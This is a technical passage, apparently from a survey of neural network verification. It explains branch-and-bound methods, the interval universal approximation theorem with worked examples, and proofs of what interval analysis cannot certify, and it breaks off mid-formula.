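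Interval analysis cannot finish this proof with the same split. On [0.5, 1], ReLU(x) is at least 0.5 and ReLU(2x − 1) is at most 1, so the lower bound is 0.4 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.1. Both neurons are already decided, so splitting neurons can't help. Splitting the input range instead raises the lower bound to 0.4 on [0.5, 0.75] and 0.15 on [0.75, 1].

Input splitting works well for networks with few inputs, because a smaller box tightens the bounds in every layer. It is usually impractical for images, since halving each of the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 network once would produce 2^3072 boxes. When Marabou divides a problem among several processors, by default it splits inputs if the network has at most ten, and neurons otherwise.

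### Adding splits to bound propagation

In g, the condition 2x − 1 ≥ 0 shortens the range of x. With many inputs, a condition z ≥ 0 cuts the box at an angle, and the formula for the smallest value of a linear function on a box doesn't account for the cut. Linear programming does, but it is slow and hard to run on graphics processors.

*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) solves this with one extra number β ≥ 0 per split. If a subproblem has the constraint z ≥ 0, the method subtracts βz from the linear lower bound during backward substitution. The bound stays valid because βz is never negative in that subproblem, so subtracting it can only lower the formula there. The subtraction can still raise the formula's smallest value on the box by cancelling other terms. For a constraint z ≤ 0, the method adds βz. Gradient ascent tunes β together with the slopes α. With the best choices of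 both, and fixed intervals on the hidden neurons, the bound equals that of the linear program with the split constraints.

Suppose the verifier splits g on the sign of x and keeps the old interval [−3, 1] for 2x − 1. In the half with x ≥ 0, the linear bound is

0.4 + x − (x + 1)/2 = −0.1 + 0.5x

Its smallest value on the original box [−1, 1] is −0.6. Subtracting 0.5x raises this to −0.1.

The same device makes the search complete. For example, the pattern in which x ≤ 0 and 2x − 1 ≥ 0 is impossible. Its formula for the margin is 1.4 − 2x, which falls to −0.6 on the box, so ordinary CROWN would have a negative bound and no neuron left to split. When x ≤ 0, adding 2x cannot increase the formula's value, so the result, 1.4, is a valid lower bound and the verifier can discard the case. In general, suitable multipliers raise the bound of an impossible case without limit.

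A graphics processor can bound many subproblems at once. Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared their method with an older verifier that used linear programs and the same rule for choosing neurons. On 100 properties of a CIFAR-10 network, the older verifier averaged 1,021 branches and 2,368 seconds, and 36% of its runs reached the one-hour limit. Their method averaged 509,609 branches in 226 seconds, and 6% of its runs reached the limit. It therefore explored roughly 5,000 times as many branches per second, partly because of its hardware.

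Splitting also proves far more than propagation alone. For an MNIST network trained against attacks, at ε = 0.3, CROWN certified 1.0% of 200 test images, while Wang, Zhang and colleagues certified 70.5% with splitting, in about 21 seconds per image. Attacks showed that no method could certify more than 76.5%.

### Choosing the neuron

A poor choice of neuron can double the work on g. If the verifier splits on 2x − 1, it prunes both subproblems. If it splits on x and keeps the old intervals, the bound is −0.1 in each half, so it must split both halves again and ends with four cases. Recomputing the intervals after the split on x would avoid the extra splits. For x ≥ 0, 2x − 1 lies in [−1, 1], and the new upper line raises the bound to 0.4. For x ≤ 0, the second neuron is inactive and the bound is also 0.4. In large networks, however, recomputing every interval after every split is slow, and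 Bunel and colleagues found that updating only some layers is sometimes enough.

Their rule for choosing a neuron, BaBSR, quickly estimates how much each split would raise the bound and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) uses these estimates to shortlist splits, then computes their actual bounds. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' tests on a deep CIFAR-10 network, FSB reduced the average number of branches from 205 to 41, but the average time fell only from 6.1 to 5.7 seconds. On a harder set of properties for another network, it cut branches by 59% and time by 48%. Choosing splits carefully therefore seems to save time mainly when the tree would otherwise be large.

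Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, take this further by simulating two levels of splits for each neuron on a shortlist. In Marabou, they score a split that decides p other neurons in one branch and q in the other as pq/(p + q + 1). A split that decides five neurons in each branch scores 2.3, while one that decides nine in one branch and one in the other scores 0.8, because the branch with only one decided would still be large. They use lookahead only near the top of the tree, where a bad choice affects the most subproblems.

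The effect of lookahead varies by verifier and problem. On one benchmark of 235 problems, Marabou with BaBSR solved 47 with lookahead and 30 without. On larger MNIST networks, the two versions solved nearly the same number. Lookahead cut the time for one hard problem from 538 seconds to 66, but raised it for an easy one from 0.2 seconds to 2.5. In α,β-CROWN, Davis and colleagues measured average speedups of 15% to 24% on proofs that needed splitting, but lookahead yielded only two additional proofs.

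If a counterexample exists, the order in which a verifier explores subproblems also affects how quickly it finds one. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses Monte Carlo tree search to prioritize the subproblems that seem most likely to contain a counterexample. For a robust network the order helps much less, since a proof has to cover every subproblem.

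### Cutting planes and learned conflicts

A finished branch can help with the rest of the tree. Suppose a verifier has proved that no counterexample has neurons 1 and 2 both active. In the mixed-integer encoding, every counterexample then satisfies

a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1

Without this inequality, the relaxed problem could, for example, set both variables to 0.6. Adding it excludes such points without excluding any counterexamples, so it can tighten the bounds in other branches. Such an inequality is called a cutting plane.

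*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) presents BICCOS, which infers cuts from branches that the verifier has already proved. It first searches several trees to collect cuts, then starts the main search with them. Ladner and colleagues list BICCOS as part of the 2026 version of α,β-CROWN, along with a more general method for including cuts in bound propagation. For small networks, α,β-CROWN can also use a mixed-integer solver with bounds from optimised slopes.

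A verifier can also reuse work by storing conflicts, which are combinations of neuron states that cannot lead to a counterexample, and skipping them later. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) carries these conflicts over to related problems. For example, a combination ruled out in one ε-ball is also ruled out in any smaller ball around the same input.

### Activations other than ReLU

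Sigmoid and tanh aren't piecewise linear, so fixing a neuron's state doesn't make it linear. A verifier can instead split the neuron's input range [l, u] and bound the function on each part with new upper and lower lines. Once the parts are small, halving one reduces the gap between its lines to about a quarter, but no finite number of splits makes the gap zero. Splitting the network's input ranges also tightens the lines.

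If the smallest margin is positive, enough splits will usually prove it, because the bounds converge to the true values. If the smallest margin is exactly zero, the search may never end, so guaranteeing termination requires a tolerance. Bunel and colleagues' general algorithm stops when its upper and lower bounds on the smallest margin differ by less than a chosen tolerance. If zero still lies between the two bounds, robustness remains undecided.

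Choosing where to split is also harder for activations other than ReLU, because BaBSR's quick estimates rely on ReLU's shape. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which verifies systems with neural network controllers, describes a rule that estimates the gain from splitting sigmoid, tanh and GeLU neurons, using linear bounds between the candidate neuron and the input. Marabou has a separate mode for sigmoid and tanh that adds linear constraints whenever its current approximation allows a false counterexample.

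### Using several processors

The branches of the tree are independent, so several processors can work on them at once. Wu and colleagues describe a mode in which Marabou divides the problem and keeps subdividing the unsolved parts to occupy idle processors. In another mode, every processor works on the whole problem with a different random seed. *FocusBranch* (2026), a branch-and-bound verifier for attacks that change only a few pixels, also divides its work among several graphics processors.

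These methods don't help if one bound computation needs more memory than a single processor has. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, tried two ways of splitting that computation across two graphics processors. The first divides both the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds. It reduced peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes, but their version uses interval analysis for some hidden neurons. The resulting bounds were sound but could be very loose. On a six-layer network, the lower bound differed from the single-processor one by up to 792.

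The second way stores half of the weights on each processor and assembles each layer's full weights just before they are needed. It gave exactly the same bounds as a single processor and reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used it to complete a branch-and-bound proof for a large residual network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. But during branch and bound, the adjustable slopes α took up more memory than the weights, and this method doesn't divide the slopes between processors.

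## Existence proofs: networks whose interval bounds are nearly exact

An exact verifier often has to split many neurons because its bounds on an ordinary network are loose. If a network's interval bounds were close to its exact range, one pass of interval analysis would prove robustness in nearly every case where it holds. Such networks exist for every continuous function on a closed and bounded domain, at any chosen tolerance. The looseness of interval analysis on ordinary networks therefore comes mostly from how their weights express a function, rather than from the function itself.

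### δ-interval approximation

Let f be a continuous function on a compact (closed and bounded) domain C, and let B be a box inside C. Write l and u for the smallest and largest values of f on B, so that its exact range is [l, u]. Write N#(B) for the interval that interval analysis computes for a network N on B. The network δ-interval approximates f if, for every box B in C,

[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ N#(B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ]

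The right-hand inclusion limits how far the bounds can extend beyond the exact range, and the left-hand one limits how far they can fall short of it. If u − l is less than 2δ, the interval on the left is empty and the left-hand inclusion holds trivially, but soundness still limits the shortfall. A single point c is also a box, so N(c) is within δ of f(c). If f takes its smallest value on B at c, then N(c) is at most l + δ, and N#(B) contains N(c) by soundness. The computed lower bound is therefore always within δ of l, and by the same argument the upper bound is always within δ of u.

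N#(B) doesn't have to contain [l, u], because interval analysis is sound for the network's range and the network only approximates f. The bounds overestimate the network's range by at most 2δ at each end, since the computed bound and the network's true extreme value both lie within δ of the extreme value of f.

### The theorem

The interval universal approximation (IUA) theorem is:

For every continuous function f on a compact domain, every squashable activation t and every δ > 0, there is a network that uses only the activation t and δ-interval approximates f.

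The interval universal approximation theorem gives the classical universal approximation theorem when applied to single points. Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved the interval theorem for ReLU networks in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019; ICLR 2020). Wang and colleagues extended it to all squashable activations (POPL 2022).

To show why the classical theorem is not enough, Baader and colleagues use the function that equals 1 for x ≤ 0, falls to 0 as 1 − x, and stays at 0 for x ≥ 1. On [0, 1], one of their two ReLU networks for this function has the exact bounds [0, 1], and the other has [0, 1.5]. Short formulas show the same effect on [0, 2]:

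| Network | Interval bounds on [0, 2] | Exact range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) | [−1, 2] | [0, 1] |
| ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |

The nested formula has exact bounds because x appears in it only once.

### Squashable activations

An activation t is squashable if it is non-decreasing and has two different finite limits, or if copies of t, combined with sums, multiples and constants, can form such a function. Sigmoid and tanh have the two limits already. ReLU grows without bound, so it needs the construction

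t′(x) = t(1 − t(−x))

For ReLU, t′ is 0 up to x = −1, equals x + 1 between −1 and 0, and stays at 1 from x = 0. It never decreases because the two sign reversals in the formula cancel. As x grows, t(−x) tends to the left limit of t, which is 0, so t′ tends to ReLU(1) = 1. As x falls, t(−x) grows without bound and t′ tends to 0. Wang and colleagues show that the same formula works for softplus and ELU, two smooth relatives of ReLU. The limits are 0 and log(1 + e), about 1.31, for softplus, and −1 and 2 for ELU.

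The input appears only once in t′, so interval analysis of t′ is exact, and the proof can treat t′ as a single activation. The identity function is not squashable, and the theorem cannot hold for it because networks with identity activations compute only affine functions.

### From an activation to an indicator

Wang and colleagues build their network from approximate step functions, which are near 0 on the left and near 1 on the right. They rescale the output of t (or t′) so that its limits are 0 and 1. For any small error θ, there is then a distance D such that t(x) is below θ for x ≤ −D and above 1 − θ for x ≥ D. Multiplying the input by a large number μ = 2D/s narrows this transition to the interval from −s/2 to s/2, where s is the spacing of a grid over the inputs. For the sigmoid with θ = 0.01, D is about 4.6, so a spacing of 0.1 needs μ of about 92.

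An indicator of a set equals 1 on the set and 0 elsewhere. The difference between two steps gives an approximate indicator of an interval [a, b]:

I(x) = t(μ(x − a + s/2)) − t(μ(x − b − s/2))

If x is in [a, b], the step at a is near 1 and the step at b is near 0, so I(x) is near 1. If x is at most a − s, both steps are near 0, and if x is at least b + s, both are near 1, so their difference, I(x), is near 0. If x is outside [a, b] but less than s away, I(x) can take values in between.

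Interval analysis reproduces these results for a box that lies entirely inside [a, b] or entirely beyond the gap on one side. For a box that crosses both ends of [a, b], the bounds can be as loose as [−1, 1], because interval analysis does not track that both steps depend on the same x.

In m dimensions, a box G is a product of intervals [a₁, b₁], …, [aₘ, bₘ], and x is in G if every coordinate is in its interval. The m one-dimensional indicators then add up to about m. If some coordinate is beyond the gap, they add up to about m − 1 or less. Another step separates these two cases:

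N_G(x) = t(μ(Σᵢ [Iᵢ(xᵢ) − (1 − 2θ)] + s/2))

Inside G, every bracket is positive, so N_G is above 1 − θ. If coordinate j is beyond the gap, its bracket is below 3θ − 1 and every other bracket is at most 2θ, so the sum is below (2m + 1)θ − 1. When θ ≤ 1/(4m + 2), this bound is at most −1/2, so the step returns less than θ for any spacing below 1/2. The outer activation keeps the bounds on N_G between 0 and 1 for every input box, even when the bounds on some Iᵢ reach −1.

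### Cutting the function into slices

The usual way to approximate f from indicators is to multiply each grid cell's indicator by a value of f in that cell and add the results. This is accurate at single points, but its interval bounds are poor. Take f(x) = x on [0, 1] and cells of width 0.1. The range [0.3, 0.7] touches five cells, counting the one that ends at 0.3, with midpoints from 0.25 to 0.65. Each of their indicators has the bounds [0, 1], so the upper bound on the sum is 0.25 + 0.35 + 0.45 + 0.55 + 0.65 = 2.25, although f never exceeds 0.7 there. A finer grid makes the values more accurate but the bounds worse, and with cells of width 0.01 the upper bound is about 20.

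Baader and colleagues avoid this by cutting f horizontally into thin slices, and Wang and colleagues adopt the idea with slices of height τ = δ/3. After shifting f so that its minimum is 0, slice i is

fᵢ(x) = min(max(f(x) − iτ, 0), τ), for i = 0, 1, …, K

where K is the maximum of f divided by τ, rounded down. The slices add up to f. Slice i is 0 where f is at most iτ, and τ where f is at least (i + 1)τ, so fᵢ/τ is close to an indicator of the region where f exceeds (i + 1)τ.

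To approximate this indicator, the construction takes every grid box on which f exceeds (i + 1)τ throughout, adds their indicators, and applies another step. The step is necessary because the boxes overlap and the sum can be large. The network is the sum of the slices:

Nᵢ(x) = t(μ(Σ N_G(x) − 1/2)) and N(x) = τ(N₀(x) + … + N_K(x))

The spacing s must be small enough that f changes by less than τ between any two inputs whose coordinates differ by at most s. Such a spacing exists because a continuous function on a compact domain is uniformly continuous.

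### A worked example

Let f(x) = x on [0, 1] and δ = 0.6, so τ = 0.2. A grid spacing of 0.1 is small enough. With ideal steps, which jump from 0 to 1, the indicator of [a, b] is 1 when a − 0.05 < x ≤ b + 0.05. A grid box [a, b] belongs to slice i if a > 0.2(i + 1). The table gives the bounds for the input range [0.3, 0.7].

| Slice i | f must exceed | Number of grid boxes | Nᵢ(x) = 1 for | Bounds on Nᵢ |
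|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 28 | x > 0.25 | [1, 1] |
| 1 | 0.4 | 15 | x > 0.45 | [0, 1] |
| 2 | 0.6 | 6 | x > 0.65 | [0, 1] |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1 | x > 0.85 | [0, 0] |
| 4 and 5 | 1.0 and 1.2 | 0 | no x | [0, 0] |

In slice 0, four grid boxes contain the whole range [0.3, 0.7], so their indicators have the bounds [1, 1]. The other indicators cannot be negative. Their total lies between 4 and 25, and the step turns this into exactly 1. In slices 1 and 2, the input 0.3 gives 0 and the input 0.7 gives 1, so [0, 1] is the true range. The only box in slice 3 starts at 0.9, too far away to matter. The network's bounds are therefore

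0.2 · ([1, 1] + [0, 1] + [0, 1] + [0, 0]) = [0.2, 0.6]

The exact range of f is [0.3, 0.7], so each bound is off by 0.1. ReLU steps give the same bounds on this range because they finish their transitions before the neighbouring grid points. With ideal steps, the error is at most 0.25 on any range, which is below the guaranteed limit of 0.6.

### Why the grid needs boxes of every size

Suppose that each slice used only single cells of width 0.1. The network would compute the same function, because every x above 0.25 still lies in the indicator of some cell in slice 0, and likewise for the other slices. But no single cell covers the range [0.7, 1], so every cell's indicator is 0 somewhere in it. Each indicator therefore has a lower bound of 0, and so does their sum. Interval analysis does not use the fact that whenever one indicator is 0, another is 1. The network's bounds would be [0, 0.8],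 and the lower bound would differ from the true minimum of 0.7 by more than δ.

When the construction uses boxes of every size, [0.7, 1] is a grid box in slices 0, 1 and 2. Its indicator has the bounds [1, 1], so all three slices have the value 1 and the network's bounds are [0.6, 0.8]. In effect, the construction stores a separate proof for every range of inputs that forms a grid box.

### Why the error stays within δ

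Take any input box B, and let G be the smallest grid box that contains it. Every point of G is within s of a point of B, so moving from B to G changes f by less than τ. The bounds on slice i then depend on the values of f on B:

- If f is at least (i + 2)τ throughout B, it exceeds (i + 1)τ throughout G. Slice i therefore includes G, whose indicator is above 1 − θ on all of B, and the bounds on Nᵢ lie between 1 − θ and 1.
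- If f is at most (i − 1)τ throughout B, every box in slice i is more than s away from B, so all the indicators are below θ. The bounds on Nᵢ lie between 0 and θ.
- Otherwise, the bounds on Nᵢ still lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose the minimum l is between pτ and (p + 1)τ. Slices 0 to p − 2 are near 1, which gives a lower bound of about (p − 1)τ, at most 2τ below l. If the maximum u is between qτ and (q + 1)τ, slices from q + 2 upwards are near 0, so the upper bound is at most about (q + 2)τ, no more than 2τ above u. The step errors add at most τ over all K + 1 slices, because θ ≤ 1/(K + 1) in the proof. Each bound is therefore off by at most 3τ = δ.

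Slices well between l and u have bounds close to [0, 1], which is accurate because f is below such a slice at one point of B and above it at another. The bounds lose precision only in the few slices near l and u, however many slices the function needs. Wang and colleagues also require θ to be at most 1/4 divided by the number of grid boxes, so that many small indicator errors cannot add up to a false 1.

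### The earlier proof for ReLU

Baader and colleagues use slices of height δ/2. ReLU ramps reach 0 and 1 exactly, so they don't need the extra τ for step errors. In their example, they cut f(x) = 3x − x³ on [−2, 2] into five slices of height 0.8, with δ = 1.6. On [−1, 1], where f ranges from −2 to 2, the network's bounds are [−2, 1.2].

Their test for whether an input lies in a grid box is more complicated. It takes the minimum of 2m ramps, two for each coordinate, and computes each minimum of two numbers as

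min(x, y) = ½ [ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x)]

Interval analysis is imprecise on this formula. If x lies in [0, 1] and y is 0, the minimum is always 0, but the computed bounds are [−0.5, 0.5]. Taking the minimum of many numbers repeats this loss of precision. Baader and colleagues compensate by making the ramps very steep. In two dimensions, each ramp falls from 1 to −7 over one grid spacing, low enough to keep the upper bound on the final minimum at or below 0. A last ReLU then sets negative values to 0.

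Wang and colleagues replace the minimum with a step applied to a sum, which is easier to analyse and needs fewer neurons.

| | Baader and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | ReLU | any squashable activation |
| Slice height | δ/2 | δ/3 |
| Test for a box | minimum of 2m ramps | step applied to a sum |
| Activations per indicator | 10m − 3 | 2m + 1, or 4m + 2 with ReLU |

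Wang and colleagues count 10m − 3 ReLUs in the earlier construction. Baader and colleagues give a formula that amounts to 6m − 1, which would be right if each minimum took two ReLUs, but the formula above uses four. For ReLU, the count in the later proof is twice 2m + 1 because each step t′ contains two ReLUs.

### The size of the network

The slices in the worked example can share indicators, so the network needs only 28. It uses six ReLUs for each indicator and two for each of the four non-empty slices, for a total of 176. A single affine layer computes f(x) = x exactly, with exact interval bounds and no ReLUs. The construction works for every continuous function but does not exploit a function's simplicity.

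The number of inputs matters far more. At spacing 0.1, the interval [0, 1] has 11 grid points and therefore 55 grid intervals. In m dimensions, there are 55^m grid boxes, and a function may need nearly all of them:

| Inputs m | Grid boxes at spacing 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55 |
| 2 | 3,025 |
| 10 | about 2.5 × 10^17 |
| 784 (an MNIST image) | about 10^1,364 |

There would be only 10^m single cells. Counting boxes of every size gives roughly 10^(2m)/2^m. Halving δ usually means halving the spacing, which multiplies the number of boxes by nearly 4^m.

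The network is wide but not deep. Each indicator has two layers of activations and the slices add a third, which makes six layers with ReLU. Mirman and colleagues describe the theorem as a result about networks with two hidden layers, but two is the depth of a single indicator.

The weights can also be very large. For two inputs at spacing 0.1, θ must be at most 1/12,100. The sigmoid approaches its limits quickly, so a stretch factor μ of about 188 is enough. Softsign, x/(1 + |x|), is also squashable but approaches its limits slowly, so it needs a μ of about 121,000. Both proofs assume exact real arithmetic. In *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that such large values can overflow on a computer and that rounding can make the formula for the minimum return a wrong answer. They therefore prove a separate theorem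 for floating-point numbers.

### Provably robust networks exist

The theorem has a direct consequence for robustness. Let f be a continuous two-class classifier that picks one class if f(x) < 0.5 and the other if f(x) ≥ 0.5. Suppose f is robust at every input in a set M, and its values on the ε-balls around these inputs all differ from 0.5 by at least some d > 0. Let N be a network that δ-interval approximates f with δ < d.

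If f is below 0.5 on a ball, it is at most 0.5 − d there, so the network's upper bound is at most 0.5 − d + δ, which is still below 0.5. If f is above 0.5 on a ball, the network's lower bound stays above 0.5 for the same reason. The network therefore makes the same predictions as f on M, and interval analysis certifies all of them.

Wang and colleagues assume only that f never equals 0.5 on the balls. If M is finite, d is positive because f is continuous and the balls are closed and bounded. If M is infinite, the values of f on the balls can come arbitrarily close to 0.5, so d can be zero. Mirman and colleagues prove that interval analysis has limits near class boundaries.

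With more than two classes, the network needs one output per class, and interval analysis has to separate the outputs. Wang and colleagues keep the winning score of f and set all the others to zero before applying the theorem. They state that the resulting scores are continuous, but in general they are not. With the scores x and 1 − x, for example, each modified score jumps between 0 and 0.5 at x = 0.5, where the winner changes. Replacing each class's score with the amount by which it exceeds the highest other score, or with zero if it doesn't, easily repairs the argument. These new scores are continuous, and at most one of them is positive at any input. If the winner's new score is at least d on a ball, applying the theorem with any δ below d/2 keeps the winner's lower bound above d/2 and every other upper bound below d/2.

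The ideal classifier f can itself be a neural network. Baader and colleagues therefore conclude that for any trained network with good accuracy, there is another that is as accurate and as easy to certify with interval analysis as the original is with a complete verifier. On a finite test set, the second network's certified accuracy can therefore equal the true robust accuracy of the first.

Wang and colleagues say the theorem also holds for zonotopes and polyhedra, because these are more precise than intervals. The theorem certainly holds for the full triangle relaxation, which is never looser than intervals. A linear bound with one fixed lower line per neuron can be looser than intervals, as it is for g with α = 1, unless the verifier also uses the interval bounds.

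### Whether an ideal classifier exists

The corollary is useful only if a robust and accurate classifier exists for the task. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) examined this for four image datasets by measuring the maximum-norm distance between images of different classes.

| Dataset | Typical ε | Smallest distance between training images of different classes |
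|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

For the last two datasets, they left out a handful of duplicate or very noisy images. In every row, the separation is more than twice ε, so the balls around images of different classes do not overlap. A classifier that picks the class with the nearest example is therefore correct and robust on all these images. After a change of at most ε, an image is within ε of its own class and at least the separation minus ε from every other class. On CIFAR-10, the difference between these two distances is at least 0.212 − 2 × 0.031 = 0.15, which gives the positive distance from the threshold that the corollary needs.

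At ε = 0.4, however, which Tramèr and colleagues used for MNIST, the balls around the two closest training images of different classes overlap, so no classifier can be correct throughout both. The measurements also cover only the images in the datasets, and Yang and colleagues note that this does not establish perfect robustness on the images' whole distribution, although test images were at least as far from training images of other classes as the training images themselves were.

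### Why the network may have to be large

For CIFAR-10, the general construction is far too large to build. To certify the nearest-example classifier on the training images, δ must be below 0.075, which requires a spacing below 0.0125. The grid then has more than 10^10,000 boxes.

A much smaller network is enough if it only has to handle a fixed list of images. It needs one box indicator for the ε-ball around each training image, and the score for a class is the sum of the indicators for its images. If the steps use ReLU, interval analysis on each ball gives the correct class a score of at least 1 and every other class a score of exactly 0. Each indicator for a CIFAR-10 image needs 12,290 ReLUs, so the 50,000 training images need about 614 million. The network's certified accuracy on the training set is 100%, but it is only a lookup table, and an image far from all the training images gets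 a score of 0 for every class.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, prove that classifying new inputs robustly can require far more parameters than classifying a fixed training set robustly. If two classes are well separated, a ReLU network with N·m parameters, up to logarithmic factors, can robustly classify N training points in m dimensions. But for some distributions, a network needs a number of parameters exponential in m to achieve low robust error on new inputs, even if a flat boundary separates the two classes. This lower bound holds for arbitrarily small perturbations.

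If the data lie on a surface of lower dimension k, the required size is exponential in k instead. Real images may therefore need much smaller networks than the worst case, but Li and colleagues show that some such distributions still need exponential size. Their lower bounds apply to any robust network, whether or not a verifier can certify it. The size of the IUA construction is therefore due partly to robustness itself, not only to the use of intervals.

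### Why training may not find it

Baader and colleagues state that they prove existence and do not provide a training method. Their construction specifies every weight, but choosing the boxes for a slice requires knowing whether f exceeds a given value throughout each grid box. If f is a trained network, checking each grid box is itself a verification problem. Wang and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no efficient construction can avoid this difficulty in general.

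Training has a further problem, because it starts from examples rather than from f. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for any training set size, there is a family of data distributions on which every learning algorithm produces classifiers with an average robust accuracy below 51%. This happens even though each distribution has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, and a simple algorithm can learn a linear classifier with 100% standard accuracy from the examples. The examples do not contain enough information to identify the robust classifier, so a larger network or a better optimiser would not help. The family is artificial, and the theorem does not show that image datasets behave this way.

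Mirman and colleagues write that the existence results "do not explain, and even contradict" the gap between certified and standard accuracy in practice. The results do not explain the gap, but they are consistent with it, because the theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists without limiting its size, while training searches among networks of a fixed size with limited data. Baader and colleagues conclude that if training fails to find a certifiable network, either the network was too small or the optimiser failed. This is correct for a fixed set of inputs on which a robust classifier is known. For new inputs, a lack of data is another possible cause, and the theorem cannot show which of the three is responsible.

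## Impossibility proofs: what intervals and convex relaxations cannot certify

The interval universal approximation theorem allows an error δ that can be arbitrarily small but not zero. No construction can remove this error in general, because some functions of a single input have no ReLU network whose interval bounds are exact on every box. Tighter relaxations fail in a similar way on functions of two inputs. These results rule out exact bounds, but a robustness proof seldom needs them.

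### Three points that intervals cannot completely certify

Take a network with one input x and one output f(x), which assigns the label +1 where f(x) is positive and −1 where it is negative. The data set consists of −2 and 2, labelled −1, and 0, labelled +1. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so the ε-balls around them don't overlap if ε is below 1.

Mirman and colleagues call a network completely provable on a data set if interval analysis proves the correct label on the ε-ball around every point, for every ε below half the smallest distance between two points. For the three points, the interval bounds must be

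- positive on [−ε, ε], and
- negative on [−2 − ε, −2 + ε] and [2 − ε, 2 + ε]

for every ε below 1. They prove that no ReLU network of any size or shape achieves this.

A network that is robust at all these radii is easy to find:

1 − |x| = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

It is positive between −1 and 1 and negative outside. But on [−ε, ε], interval analysis gives it a lower bound of 1 − 2ε instead of the true minimum, 1 − ε, so the analysis can certify the middle point only for ε below 0.5.

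### Why equal values force imprecision

A completely provable network f would have to be positive everywhere between −1 and 1 and negative just outside. Because f is continuous, it would equal 0 at both −1 and 1. The proof shows that interval analysis cannot handle two equal values like these precisely.

The central theorem applies to any ReLU network that takes the same value v at two different points. For a network with one input variable, it guarantees that the computed bounds include v on some interval strictly between those points. In the example, the bounds therefore include 0 on some interval [a, b] with −1 < a ≤ b < 1. Let ε be the larger of |a| and |b|, so ε < 1. The ball [−ε, ε] contains [a, b], so its bounds also include 0, and interval analysis cannot prove that f is positive there.

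The network for 1 − |x| shows where the imprecision comes from. Its two ReLUs output (0, 1) at x = −1 and (1, 0) at x = 1. Both pairs add up to 1, so the network outputs 0. Their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), also adds up to 1. No input produces that pair, but interval analysis already allows it on [−0.5, 0.5], where each ReLU ranges from 0 to 0.5. Mirman and colleagues extend this argument to all ReLU networks by induction over a network's operations.

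The journal version, *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2022), extends the result to non-invertible functions in general. If a network computes such a function, interval analysis of that network cannot be precise everywhere. The proof also covers bounded monotone activations, but not the absolute value activation. A network with that activation can compute 1 − |x| using x only once, so its interval bounds are exact. In preliminary experiments, though, Mirman and colleagues found that such activations made networks no easier to train or certify.

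Researchers in classical interval computation knew of a similar limit. *Simplest Polynomial for Which Naive (Straightforward) Interval Computations Cannot Be Exact* discusses polynomials for which interval analysis cannot give the exact range, however the formula is rewritten.

### Why this does not contradict universal approximation

For every radius below 1, some network lets interval analysis certify all three points at that radius. A network with two ReLUs is enough:

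f(x) = 1 − [ReLU(x − 1 + w) + ReLU(−x − 1 + w)]/w

The function equals 1 up to a distance of 1 − w from the origin, then falls steeply and crosses zero at −1 and 1. Interval analysis proves that it is positive on [−ε, ε] for every ε below 1 − w/2, and negative on the balls of radius ε around −2 and 2 for every ε below 1. With w = 0.02, it certifies the points −2, 0 and 2 at every radius below 0.99. A smaller w brings this limit closer to 1 but makes the slope, 1/w, steeper.

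The interval universal approximation theorem leads to the same conclusion. The ideal classifier 1 − |x| is at least 1 − ε on [−ε, ε], so a δ-interval approximation of it is certifiable there if δ is below 1 − ε. The theorem provides such a network for any fixed ε below 1, but the network may depend on ε. Complete provability, the subject of the three-point theorem, requires a single network to work for all these radii, and the bound on δ shrinks to zero as ε approaches 1.

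The journal version calls it a paradox that every data set can be robustly classified, but some simple ones cannot be *provably* robustly classified with intervals. The impossibility holds only under the definition of complete provability. At any single radius below the limit, interval analysis can certify the three points.

### Alternating points and one hidden layer

Mirman and colleagues prove a second limit, which applies at a fixed radius but only to networks with one hidden layer. The data points are 2, 4, 6 and so on, with labels alternating between −1 and +1. The network must output each point's label exactly, and interval analysis must prove the correct sign on the ball of radius r around each point. For any r up to 1, this is impossible with ⌈2/r⌉ + 5 or more points, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. This threshold is nine points at r = 0.5 and 25 at r = 0.1. A robust network with one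 hidden layer exists for any number of points, such as one whose graph zigzags between −1 and 1.

This happens because a ReLU that switches on at some input stays on for all larger inputs. Later neurons can cancel its slope, so the function may be flat there, but interval analysis adds the absolute values of all the slopes. Neurons that switch on as the input decreases cause the same problem at the other end. Mirman and colleagues show that with enough points, this sum at one end becomes so large that the interval around some point must include zero.

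When r is below 0.5, the theorem holds only if the outputs must be exactly −1 and +1. Suppose r = 0.4 and the outputs at successive points are −1, 6, −36, 216, ..., with the function flat on each ball and straight in between. The interval bounds are about 1.3 and 10.7 on the second ball, and the upper bound is about −3.3 on the third, so both signs are correct. Each output is six times as large as the last, so it stays larger than the error that the accumulated slopes add to the bounds, and one hidden layer is enough to certify any number of points. The abstract of the 2021 version omits the condition on the outputs, which makes the theorem look stronger than it is.

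A second hidden layer also removes the limit. The function

s(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x − a)/w)

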